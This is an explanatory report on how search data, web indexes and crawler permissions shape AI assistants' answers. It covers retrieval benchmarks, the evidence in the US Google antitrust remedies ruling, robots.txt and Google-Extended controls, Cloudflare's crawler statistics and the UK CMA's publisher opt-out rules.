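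The researchers call the data-sharing simulation speculative. It applies a curve from new queries to all queries and does not account for any response by Google. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans overall, and nobody in the study searched on a phone. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

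### The same model with a different index

People choose a search engine partly by habit, but an AI assistant's answers depend on what its retrieval system returns. Researchers can measure how much retrieval matters by keeping the language model fixed and changing the retrieval system. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a common test for this. Its 830 questions require hard-to-find evidence from several documents, and the assistant searches a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents instead of the live web. Human checkers verified the documents that support the answers, and the rest of the collection includes pages that look relevant but don't help.

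In one test, the researchers added millions of general web pages to the collection, making it almost a hundred times larger. They used Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a retriever that searched by vectors, as Microsoft's Web IQ does. Accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11%, or from 86 correct answers to 59. The collection already held the evidence for the answers, so the extra pages mostly gave the retriever more chances to return irrelevant pages.

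The effect depended on the retrieval method. BM25, an older method that matches keywords and gives more weight to rare words, found relevant documents more often in the larger collection, probably because more pages give a better estimate of which words are rare.

A larger index can therefore make answers worse if the ranking isn't good enough. But the test leaves out the main benefit of a large index, which is that it may contain a page that a smaller one lacks. *CORE* (2026) includes a more realistic version, which runs the BrowseComp-Plus questions on a web collection of 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words) that was assembled independently of the questions.

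*CAFE* (2026) did the opposite, keeping retrieval fixed and changing the model. It trained Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller Alibaba model, to search better, and the model's share of exactly right answers on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 4.4% to 7.7%. The gain is about as large as the loss from the bigger collection, but the two tests used different models and may have scored answers differently, so comparing them can't establish whether the model or the retrieval matters more. Both models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one might notice that its first search had failed and try another.

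None of these tests changed the click records used to rank results. Click data improved Cliqz's results for rare queries, and the choice of retrieval system affects an assistant's answers. Click data would therefore probably improve an assistant's answers to rare questions, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

### Platform data and general ability

One could make a stronger claim, that the data from a company's platforms decides how capable its AI is overall. Comparing Meta with Anthropic is a good test, because Meta's platforms are far larger. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index, an overall benchmark score, and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. An OpenAI model was in second place. (The Meta score is not for Muse Wonder Full, the other model in that release.)

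These scores show that other factors can outweigh a very large advantage in platform data in determining a model's general ability. They don't show that platform data is useless, because Meta and Anthropic also differ in their staff, training methods and use of computing power, and Muse Wonder might have scored even lower without that data. Owning platforms doesn't rule out a strong model, since Google owns every layer and Gemini 4 is among the best models available.

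Benchmarks measure little of an assistant's ability to answer fresh or personal questions. They give every model the same tasks, and the correct answers have to stay correct long enough for a fair comparison. They are therefore poorly suited to testing whether an assistant knows which flights an airport cancelled this morning, and they can't test whether it knows which of those flights the user had booked. A model that scores 44 may answer the second question if it can read the user's email, while a model that scores 65 can't answer it without that access.

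### Where the studies agree and clash

In both the studies of new queries and the Cliqz experiment, extra data helped most where an engine had little of it, as the click-rate arithmetic predicted. The research differs more sharply on policy. Klein and colleagues call mandatory data sharing necessary but not sufficient for competition in search, while the simulations for Bing suggest it would change almost nothing.

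The Cliqz and Bing results differ partly because the two studies looked at different rivals. Bing already has a lot of data. If Bing's learning curve also held for an engine with a tenth of its traffic, that engine's click rate would start at about 21.7%, and Google's data would raise it by about 3 points, compared with 1.3 for Bing. This is a rough extrapolation, but it fits what happened at Cliqz. The studies also differed in what they measured, since the Cliqz experiment measured the quality of results and the Bing simulation estimated how many people would switch engines because of it. Neither tested whether a small engine with much better results would gain users.

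Companies that build AI assistants may respond to search quality more than people do. A person who has never tried Bing won't notice that it has improved, but an assistant company can run the same thousand queries through several suppliers and compare the results. OpenAI's purchases of Google's results suggest that a small improvement in a rival's results could matter to companies that buy search, even if it never changed which search engine people use.

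## What the Google trial revealed about search data and Gemini

Academic researchers have no access to Google's click logs, but a court gained access to part of them through the US antitrust case. The Department of Justice and 11 states sued in October 2020, accusing Google of illegally protecting its monopoly in web search. According to the Department of Justice (2025), the trial began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks, and the court ruled against Google in a 277-page decision in August 2024. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, under contracts that kept rivals out.

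A 15-day remedies hearing followed in spring 2025, and by then much of the argument was about AI. *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued on 2 September, contains Mehta's findings and repeats the main figures on search data from the 2024 ruling.

### Evidence gathered for a judge

Trial evidence has advantages over company blog posts and outside measurements because the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question Google's staff under oath. In one internal document, Google's staff called learning from user feedback "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years". Their statement carries more weight than a press release because they wrote it for colleagues.

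Two exhibits suggested that Google's measure of a page's popularity uses records of visits from its Chrome browser, which would directly link two of the layers Google owns. The plaintiffs wanted rivals to receive the measure but offered no testimony about it, and Judge Mehta refused to order its release on an uncertain record. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether the measure uses Chrome data.

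The public version of the opinion redacts some of the most useful numbers, including the share of US searches that trigger AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's results. Other evidence may never have been written down, since Mehta noted Google's "aggressive efforts to avoid creating a paper trail". Many witnesses also had a stake in the outcome, since Google stood to lose its exclusive hold on data that rivals would receive.

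The testimony describes products as they were in spring 2025 or earlier, and outsiders may not get such a broad view again. In a September 2025 brief, Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' request for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and documents unreasonable.

### How much more Google sees

In 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of US searches, or nine times as many as all its rivals combined. On mobile devices it handled about 95%, or 19 times as many. Half of all US queries went through defaults that the illegal contracts covered. Mehta concluded that the contracts had contributed directly and significantly to Google's lead, but declined to calculate how much of it was due to them.

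Michael Whinston, an economist for the plaintiffs, looked at 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing during one week. Of these, 93% were searched only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

The 93% figure sounds worse than it is, because a phrase that one person typed once counts as much as "facebook". According to a Google document in evidence, rare queries make up 90% of all distinct queries but only about a third of searches, which is close to their share in Bing's logs. Logs covering more than a week would probably also have shown more overlap.

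Still, rare queries may matter even more to assistants than to search engines. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on rare queries. Fresh queries cause a similar problem. Someone who types "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September, and an engine with more users has more chances to detect the change.

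Mehta also considered the study by Allcott and colleagues, which found that giving Bing Google's data would barely change its market share. He pointed out that the study covered only desktop computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's browser and its quality is close to Google's. On mobile, Bing has 1.3% of searches and is far worse than Google, so more data could arguably help it more there. The argument is reasonable, but no one has tested it.

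### Two ways to learn from clicks

According to the District Court, Google uses search data to decide which pages to crawl, how often to return to them, which to keep in the index and how to order the results. One Google document describes choosing what to crawl by cutting a trillion links down to the 100 billion that the company processes for possible indexing.

Navboost, one of Google's core ranking systems, is essentially a very large table of which web results people clicked for each query over 13 months. A related system, Glue, adds the other items on the results page, such as maps and images, and also records how long people hover over a result. Bing would need more than 17.5 years to collect as much data as Navboost uses, so Google collects it about 16 times as fast.

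RankEmbed is a deep-learning model that relies less on memory. It matches queries to pages by meaning, so it can find a good page that lacks some of the words the user typed. Google trains it on search logs and scores from human raters. It needs a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, yet it produces better results. Google's vice president of search, Pandu Nayak, testified that it helped particularly with rare queries.

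It is unclear whether a smaller search engine has enough data to train such a model, because the opinion redacts the percentage that Google takes from the 70 days of logs it uses for RankEmbed. At the ratio above, Bing would need about 11 days to collect as much data as 1% of those logs contain, and about three years to match all of them. An engine much smaller than Bing would take proportionally longer. Nayak called the data a "small fraction" of Google's traffic, which suggests that the true percentage is nearer the low end. If so, Bing may already have enough examples, and a lack of data would explain less of its weakness on rare queries than the Navboost comparison implies.

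Mehta considered both kinds of data part of what Google gained from its illegal contracts. The judgment requires Google to share the click data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors.

### How search reaches Gemini

Google's search business contributes to Gemini's training mainly through its crawler. Google trains the model partly on the Google Common Corpus, which it draws from Docjoins, a store of crawled pages. The main part of Docjoins holds public web documents that Googlebot has visited at least once in the last few months. The number of documents is not disclosed, but an internal document describes Common Crawl, a free public collection of just over 3 billion pages, as "much smaller".

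Clicks seem to matter little in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Google doesn't use click or query data in this stage. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified that the company had considered doing so and decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Google does use "Search data" to adapt a Gemini model for writing AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs never established what those data were or how much they helped.

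Search data have a clearer role when Gemini answers a question. If someone asks the Gemini app which flights airlines have cancelled today, the model writes search queries. A Google system called FastSearch then retrieves a small number of documents, ranks them with signals from RankEmbed and returns a shortened list of results for the model to read.

Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that FastSearch is faster than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, and that its results are lower quality. Google doesn't use it for the results page that people see.

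Other companies can't buy FastSearch directly, but Google builds it into Vertex AI, a Google Cloud product that customers can use to ground their own applications. These customers get information from the results but not the ranked results. Reid said this limit protects Google's intellectual property.

The Gemini app also gets its web results through Vertex, but it can use parts of other Search features, such as the Knowledge Graph, that Google withholds from outside customers. The Knowledge Graph is a database of five billion people, places and things, with 500 billion connections between them.

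This is the clearest example of unequal access in the opinion, since Google's assistant and Google's customers use the same service but only the assistant gets the extra material. It is unclear how much this improves Gemini's answers. The advantage has little to do with clicks. Google builds the Knowledge Graph from data feeds, web pages and details sent in by local businesses, which thousands of employees and contractors help process. Mehta refused to make Google share the Knowledge Graph because it came mostly from these sources, while the illegal contracts had brought Google searches and clicks.

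Some fresh information doesn't depend on the web index either. Reid mentioned agreements under which outside companies send Google real-time data, including flight data. Mehta thought rivals could probably buy such feeds on ordinary commercial terms. An assistant with a good flight feed might answer the question about cancellations without searching the web.

### What the AI companies wanted from Google

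OpenAI asked Google for a partnership to ground ChatGPT in Google's search results. Google declined, but agreed to supply Meta with a search interface for grounding. The District Court recorded the refusal without giving Google's reason.

One explanation comes from foreclosure theory, in which a supplier protects its own assistant most by refusing to supply the strongest competitor. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with more than 200 million for Meta AI and 140 million for the Gemini app. But a disagreement over price or a fear that OpenAI would copy the results could have led to the same two decisions.

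Turley testified that quality problems with outside search suppliers had led OpenAI to build its own index. OpenAI first aimed to answer 80% of ChatGPT's queries from that index. The other 20% are much harder because they depend on sources that OpenAI rarely sees or doesn't know exist. Turley said access to the data underlying Google's index would speed up the work.

Google's refusal did not keep its results out of ChatGPT, which was still using scraped Google results for fast-changing questions in July 2026.

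Other companies disagreed about how much a bigger index would help. Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, said the company had built its index for $10 million and that enlarging it further would soon improve quality only "somewhat". Gabriel Weinberg, chief executive of the search engine DuckDuckGo, thought Google's user data would probably let a company build a large index years sooner. DuckDuckGo has fewer resources than OpenAI and had more to gain from an order, so Weinberg may have overestimated the time saved.

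Mehta asked Apple's Eddy Cue, whom Google had called as a witness, what it would take for a competitor to challenge Google as the default search engine in Safari. Cue said that AI companies already had good enough language models and were held back only by the size of their search indexes. Google could cite this as evidence that serious competitors had arrived, and the plaintiffs as evidence that those competitors still needed something Google had.

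Google's experts argued that sharing would weaken everyone's reasons to innovate. The economist Kevin Murphy said Google would keep less of the return on its investments and rivals would copy instead of building. James Allan, a computer scientist, testified that a rival could use the click data to train a language model to imitate Google's ranking. But under questioning, Allan said he had studied whether rivals could improve, "not whether they could be as good as Google".

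Mehta thought the danger of imitation was overstated, and in their brief the Department of Justice and the states called Google's intellectual property arguments exaggerated. Under a 2010 agreement with Yahoo Japan, Google had also shared data comparable to what Mehta ordered it to share, which weakens its argument, at least for basic index data such as page addresses and crawl dates.

### AI as a threat to Google, and Google as a threat to AI

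Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that when the government sued in 2020, there was little sign that generative AI would become one of the biggest factors in the case. Even at the 2023 trial, no witness described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did.

Mehta agreed that AI products had become a competitive threat. People ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But chatbots had not replaced search. People rarely used them to find a particular website or to shop, and Google's US searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews appeared. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment on 5 December, the court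 again called generative AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines.

Mehta was also concerned that Google's dominance in search would carry over into AI. He wrote that the remedies were as much about preventing this as about competition among search engines, so he let AI companies qualify for Google's data.

The plaintiffs didn't prove that Google's dominance in search was already carrying over to AI. Their AI expert, Greg Durrett, testified that a better search index should logically lead to better grounded answers, but declined to say whether Google's AI products were better than its competitors'. Google's expert Lorin Hitt found that its models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or on technical benchmarks, and Judge Mehta accepted this. Mehta also refused to make Google share the data it uses to train Gemini, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Google's larger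 supply of search data made its AI answers better.

Standard benchmarks hardly test fresh information, so this is weaker evidence against an advantage than it seems. Gemini's small share of chatbot use was also inconclusive, because its audience grew quickly that year. The evidence at the hearing could show that Google had no obvious lead in AI, but not whether Gemini would have been worse without Google Search.

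### How much of the index grounding needs

The court found that FastSearch retrieves fewer documents for each query. This doesn't establish that a competitor would need much less than Google's full index, even if Gemini works well with this lower-quality version of Search. FastSearch could still be choosing its documents from the entire index, and a competitor's smaller index might lack the right page.

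FastSearch is better evidence that grounding doesn't need Google's full ranking process. This makes sense because a person mostly looks at the first few results, while a model can read them all and ignore the poor ones. There are limits, though, since accuracy in the BrowseComp-Plus test fell with a larger collection. A company with a good index and a less refined ranking system might therefore do well at grounding, and the index would be the harder part to build.

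The plaintiffs saw FastSearch as part of the problem because it depends on RankEmbed, which was trained on data that Google had gained partly through illegal contracts, and because Google keeps the ranked results from competitors. They asked Mehta to make Google license FastSearch results to rivals and stop blocking competitors' products from working with its grounding service.

Google argued that FastSearch is its own technology and that competition in AI is already intense. Competitors can also buy search results from Microsoft and Brave. Mehta noted that Brave took only about two years to build an index that could supply all of its own results. A newcomer can evidently build a working index quickly, although Brave's example gives little indication of how well such an index handles rare queries.

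In the District Court, Judge Mehta refused to stop Google from favouring its own AI products, partly because Meta, Microsoft and xAI do the same with theirs. He also rejected the plaintiffs' request for FastSearch results, because those results would not help search engines improve and Google didn't license them directly to anyone. He noted that the plaintiffs had never asked him to bar Google from refusing to sell Vertex to a competitor. His ruling requires Google to license ordinary search results to qualified competitors, but lets Google refuse them the grounding service that Gemini uses.

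## Which crawlers websites admit

A search index can hold only pages that websites let a crawler copy. Many sites now block AI companies' crawlers but still allow Google's, because they depend on visitors from Google Search. Google also uses the copied pages for AI answers. Its AI products may therefore draw on pages that competitors must pay for or do without. This advantage would result from website owners' choices rather than from Google refusing to sell something.

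### How robots.txt works

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website and lists crawlers by name, each with its own rules. A newspaper that runs a live page on flight cancellations might write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /login/

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/2019/
```

A single slash stands for the whole site, so the lines for GPTBot disallow OpenAI's training crawler everywhere. Googlebot may copy everything except the login pages. Google-Extended is a setting that limits some of Google's AI uses. Here it covers the archive except for 2019, because a longer path takes precedence over a shorter one.

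Robots.txt is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Google says that its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect the file when they crawl automatically. Other operators are less reliable. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues varied the rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. To enforce its rules, a site needs a firewall that rejects requests from particular bots.

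The number of websites refusing AI crawlers rose quickly once AI companies began collecting text at scale. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. Within a year, robots.txt rules put about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, off limits to AI crawlers. For text from C4's most actively maintained sources, the share was 28%.

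Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. An AI company that obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, estimated that blocking AI crawlers reduced human visits to large publishers by 14%. The reason is unclear, and publishers that block crawlers may differ from the rest in ways the comparison does not account for.

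### Why a site could not keep its pages out of Google's AI answers

For years, no available setting let a newspaper get visitors from Google Search while stopping Google from answering readers' questions with the paper's reporting.

A website could block Google's crawler, Googlebot, but it would then lose most of its search visitors and the advertising income they bring. Google has about 90% of the UK search market, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel in *Google's AI advantage*, a post by the internet company Cloudflare. They found that almost no website blocks Googlebot completely. Where sites restrict it, the rules often cover pages that don't matter for search, such as logins.

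The newspaper could also limit the text that Google shows from its pages with a tag such as "nosnippet". Google recommended such tags to site owners who wanted to restrict what its AI features in Search could show. However, "nosnippet" also removes the preview from the ordinary search result, so fewer people may click on it. A stronger tag, "noindex", removes the page from Google Search.

Google-Extended, the remaining option, has no crawler of its own. Googlebot or another Google robot collects the page, and Google then checks robots.txt to see whether it may use the page for the Gemini app and Vertex AI. The setting covers both training and grounding for these products. Google says it does not affect Search, so a site can use it without losing search visitors. But *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) points out that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, are part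 of Search, so Google-Extended did not stop them from using the newspaper's pages.

The newspaper could therefore refuse the Gemini app much as it could refuse ChatGPT, but it had no comparable way to refuse the AI features in Search, which reach far more people. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published in June 2026, reports more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

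Google-Extended did not stop all AI training either. At the US remedies hearing in May 2025, Eli Collins of Google DeepMind confirmed to a government lawyer that even when publishers had opted out of training, Google's search division could still train Gemini on their pages for use in Search. According to an internal document presented in court, Google had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in a set of training data because publishers had opted out.

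The document probably described a selected part of Google's data, perhaps one with many news sites, so it does not show that half the web had opted out. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so 160 billion would be about 1% of a large model's training text. But the testimony is clear that the opt-out applied to some divisions of Google and not to others.

### How much more Googlebot sees

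Cloudflare delivers and protects many websites, so it can count the pages each crawler fetches from them. In October and November 2025, Googlebot reached 11.6% of the pages in Cloudflare's sample and GPTBot reached 3.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*. At the end of January 2026, Palmieri and Hufnagel published figures for a two-month period in which Googlebot reached about 8% of the sampled pages. The last column of the table below divides that 8% by each multiple.

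| Crawler | Owner | Googlebot's pages as a multiple of this crawler's | Share of sampled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.70 | 4.7% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 1.76 | 4.5% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 2.99 | 2.7% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 3.26 | 2.5% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 5.09 | 1.6% |
| Applebot | Apple | 14.87 | 0.5% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 166.98 | 0.05% |

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these numbers. It sells AI Crawl Control, a tool that blocks AI crawlers, and the post argues that regulators should make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. If they did, Cloudflare's customers could use the tool to block Google's AI crawler without losing their search visitors.

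Cloudflare has also publicised a higher figure than its latest one. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that Google sees 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI and 4.8 times as much as Microsoft. PPC Land's *Google sees 3x more web content than OpenAI through crawler monopoly* compares the 3.2 with the 1.76 in Cloudflare's own post. The 3.2 matches the autumn sample, so Prince was probably using older data.

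Google leads in both samples, but site permissions explain only part of its lead. Among customers using Cloudflare's tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Site owners therefore rarely blocked Bingbot, yet it reached fewer pages than GPTBot. Microsoft evidently crawls much less than sites would allow.

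Anthropic's figures also suggest that the number of pages a crawler sees depends partly on its company's own decisions. In December 2025 Prince said that Google saw 4.8 times as many pages as Anthropic, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. By the end of January the ratio had fallen to 1.70. Website owners probably didn't change which crawlers they admit that quickly, so either Anthropic crawled far more or the samples differed.

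A better test would count the pages that each crawler requested and was refused. The closest figure is Cloudflare's count of 416 billion AI requests blocked between July and December 2025, but that count includes repeated requests for the same page.

The comparison with OpenAI is also incomplete, because the published list leaves out its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. The figures also do not show how often a crawler returns. A page on flight cancellations counts once whether Googlebot fetched it every ten minutes or once in two months. PerplexityBot's tiny share is a poor guide to what Perplexity can find, because the company also licenses other firms' crawls.

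### Complaints in Washington, Brussels and London

Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, sued Google in a US federal court in September 2025, alleging that Google makes publishers supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. Penske says that about a fifth of the Google searches that link to its sites show an AI Overview, and that by the end of 2024 its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send visitors to a wider range of sites. Income from shopping links can fall for other reasons, so these figures don't prove that AI Overviews caused the decline.

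The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the same practice in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment or a way to refuse and still appear in Search. It is also examining YouTube, where the Commission said uploaders must let Google train AI on their videos while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from doing so. If that is right, YouTube is a clearer example of privileged access than Googlebot, because Google itself sets the terms that keep rivals out. The investigation was still open in June 2026, when CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggested that a new opt-out from Google might ease the Commission's concerns.

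The UK acted sooner because its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), no longer has to prove a breach of competition law first. Under an act that took effect in January 2025, the CMA can give a powerful company "strategic market status" and then set rules for that company's conduct. It gave Google this status in general search on 10 October 2025 and consulted on publisher rules in January 2026.

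The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dated 3 June, covers pages that Google collects for search. Google must let publishers withhold these pages from AI training and grounding, in Search and in products such as Gemini. It must not rank or display a site less favourably in ordinary results for opting out. It must also explain how it uses the pages, credit them clearly in AI answers, and tell publishers how users engage with them in those answers.

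Publishers and Google disagreed most about fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Publishers warned that if the rules covered only grounding, Google could fine-tune its models on the same pages instead. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost visitors. It added that leaving pages out of fine-tuning could make Google worse at judging their relevance, because the models behind AI answers may also help rank search results.

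The CMA sided with the publishers. Google then told the regulator that it could stop fine-tuning the models used only for AI answers in Search on pages withheld through Google-Extended. This would close much of the gap that Collins described, but only for future fine-tuning, since Google said it could not remove pages already used to train the models.

On other points the CMA gave publishers less than they wanted. Many asked for separate choices on training and grounding. Google objected that publishers would "free-ride" by accepting grounding, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require the split outside Search. It also did not require separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a newspaper that thinks it needs AI Overviews cannot use the new rules to leave only AI Mode.

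Like Cloudflare, many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A newspaper could then block the AI crawler at its own firewall without relying on Google to honour a setting. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA judged it about as effective as improving the settings but more expensive, because Google would have to crawl much of the web twice. Google runs other crawlers, but the CMA considered them too small to show what a second Googlebot would cost. Microsoft, too, called separation disproportionate. According to Cloudflare, Microsoft's Bingbot also collects pages for both search and AI.

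The main rules took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in Search. It had argued that this would require constant recrawling, but the CMA saw no evidence for that.

The rules don't require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the CMA that opting out was not viable for them because AI Overviews appear so prominently on the results page. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the News Media Association, called the rules a "significant step" but said that fair payment would need strong political support, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*. The CMA says it will work on further measures if Google and publishers don't reach a fair exchange.

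### The opt-outs on offer in late 2026

Google began testing an opt-out for AI features in Search on the day the CMA issued its rules. It started with some UK sites and made the setting available worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google's help page *Search generative AI control* explains how the setting works. A site owner opts out in Search Console, Google's tool for managing a site's presence in search. Within a few days, AI Overviews and AI Mode stop linking to the site and stop using its pages to ground answers. The owner can apply the setting to one directory, so the newspaper could withhold its travel section but not its sports pages.

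| Control | What it stops | What Google can still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nosnippet" tag | Text previews, including in AI answers within Search | List the page without a preview; train AI on it |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Use the page in ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| New Search Console setting | Links and grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Use the page in ordinary results; train AI on it |

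The newspaper needs both Google-Extended and the new setting, which are changed in different places, to refuse every AI use that Google lets it refuse and still appear normally in Search. Even then, Google may use the newspaper's pages to run Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems understand the language of queries. Sites that do nothing remain included, although some publishers had asked the CMA to make Google get consent first.

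Publishers that opt out lose any visitors that AI answers would have brought, and they struggle to estimate how many. Southern (2026) noted in June, in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, that Google had released the setting without the click data needed to judge it. Google's first reports showed how often pages appeared in AI answers, and in which countries, but not how many people clicked.

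News sites face a further risk because Google sometimes puts its Top Stories list inside an AI Overview. John Shehata of the news analytics firm NewzDash expects publishers that opt out to lose their place in those lists too, but Google had not confirmed this, according to Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now*.

A broader opt-out from AI training is due in 2027. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to support one shared robots.txt signal for it, so site owners would no longer have to maintain a list of each company's crawlers. Kelley's draft standard, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, implements this with an ordinary robots.txt entry that names a purpose instead of a crawler, so rules for older crawlers keep working unchanged.

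The companies will apply the signal differently. At Google it will also cover grounding in Gemini, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Sites that now use the "NoArchive" or "NoCache" tags to refuse Microsoft's AI will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. 久遠 (2026) reports in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ IETFで標準化議論* that Google-Extended will continue alongside the signal.

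### What happens after the copy

When a crawler fetches a page from a newspaper's website, the server logs the time, the page, the crawler's IP address and the name it sent. Google-Extended never appears in the log because no crawler uses that name. A Googlebot visit looks the same in the log whether Google then lists the page in search results, draws on it for an AI Overview or trains a model on it.

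Site owners sometimes learn little from a crawler's name. On 23 November 2026, Google added twelve crawlers and fetchers to its documentation. According to Google's *Changelog*, they already existed, and site owners had asked about high-volume visitors of this kind.

When a company gives its crawlers separate names for separate purposes, a website's log shows more about why a page was copied. It doesn't show how the page is used afterwards, and a company may share one crawl between purposes, as OpenAI does. The CMA made the same point about splitting Googlebot, since someone would still have to monitor Google's internal systems to make sure that pages collected for search did not reach its AI products.

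For now the CMA relies mainly on information from Google. Google must submit a compliance report every six months in the first year, and normally once a year after that. Several publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA declined to require one. It can order an expert report or demand evidence later if it has concerns.

The rules also forbid Google from getting around an opt-out by other means, such as paying another company to crawl the site. But Google may still use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld. If a Gemini answer repeats the newspaper's reporting, the newspaper can't tell from its logs whether Google broke the rules, used a copy from such a dataset, or found the same facts on another site.

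## Stored copies of the web and the sale of search results

A company gets a copy of every page its crawler visits. It can use the stored copy, or cache, to answer many later questions without visiting the website again. Companies without a crawler can buy search results from companies that have one, or take them without permission. The terms on which they get those results determine how much Google gains from owning an index.

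### What a stored copy is good for

Stored copies are useful mainly because they are faster. A live page loads only as fast as its website responds, and one question may need several pages. Exa, which sells web search to AI developers, therefore serves stored copies by default, according to its *Content Freshness*. Developers can set a maximum age in hours, and Exa fetches the page again if its copy is older. Exa advises most customers to use this setting only where old text would be useless, as with prices and availability.

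A fresh copy of a web page can still be wrong. Firecrawl, which copies web pages for developers, distinguishes the age of a copy from whether its information is still true. If an airline cancels a flight and the airport hasn't updated its page, a copy made one second ago will show the flight as running.

A stored copy also remains after a site changes, blocks or deletes the page. Many news sites have blocked AI crawlers since 2023, so a company that copied their articles earlier and kept them may already have material that a newcomer would have to pay for, if it can lawfully use it. Dated copies of the same page also show what changed, for instance when an airline rewrites its refund policy.

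Google's assistant probably doesn't have much of an advantage in access to stored copies of the web. The main part of Docjoins, the store of crawled pages described at the US trial, covers pages that Googlebot visited in the last few months, a short period for an archive. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of web pages that anyone can read.

### The end of Google's public cache

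Until 2024 anyone could read Google's stored copy of a page through a link beside the search result or by typing "cache:" before the address. The links disappeared in late January 2024. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for Search, confirmed the change and said Google would soon remove the whole feature, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Search officially retires cache link*. PPC Land reported that Google ended the feature on 24 September 2024.

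Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Drops Cache Link From Search Results* quotes Sullivan's explanation that Google built the feature when pages often failed to load, and that loading had since greatly improved. This is a reasonable account of the feature's original purpose, but people had found other uses for it that better page loading doesn't replace. MobileSyrup mentioned journalists who checked whether a company had added or removed text, and readers whose region blocked a site.

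Google added links to the Internet Archive about two weeks before the feature ended. The Archive can show what a page used to contain, but not which version Google has stored. Someone who suspects that Gemini answered from an outdated copy has therefore lost the easiest way to check.

### Assistants that read the copy

Google still uses its stored copies, and Gemini can read them. Google Cloud's *URL context* describes a tool that lets developers give Gemini up to 20 web addresses in one request. The tool first looks for each page in Google's index and visits the website only if the page isn't there.

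Because the tool checks the index first, it can return current text for a new page but outdated text for an updated one. If an airport publishes a new page about a storm at noon, the tool will probably find nothing in the index and fetch the live page. If the airport instead updates its usual departures page at noon, the tool may find the morning's copy and stop there. Google Cloud warns that some of the information may be stale. In its sample response, the record that comes with the answer lists each address and whether retrieval succeeded, but it gives no date and doesn't show whether the text came from the index or the website.

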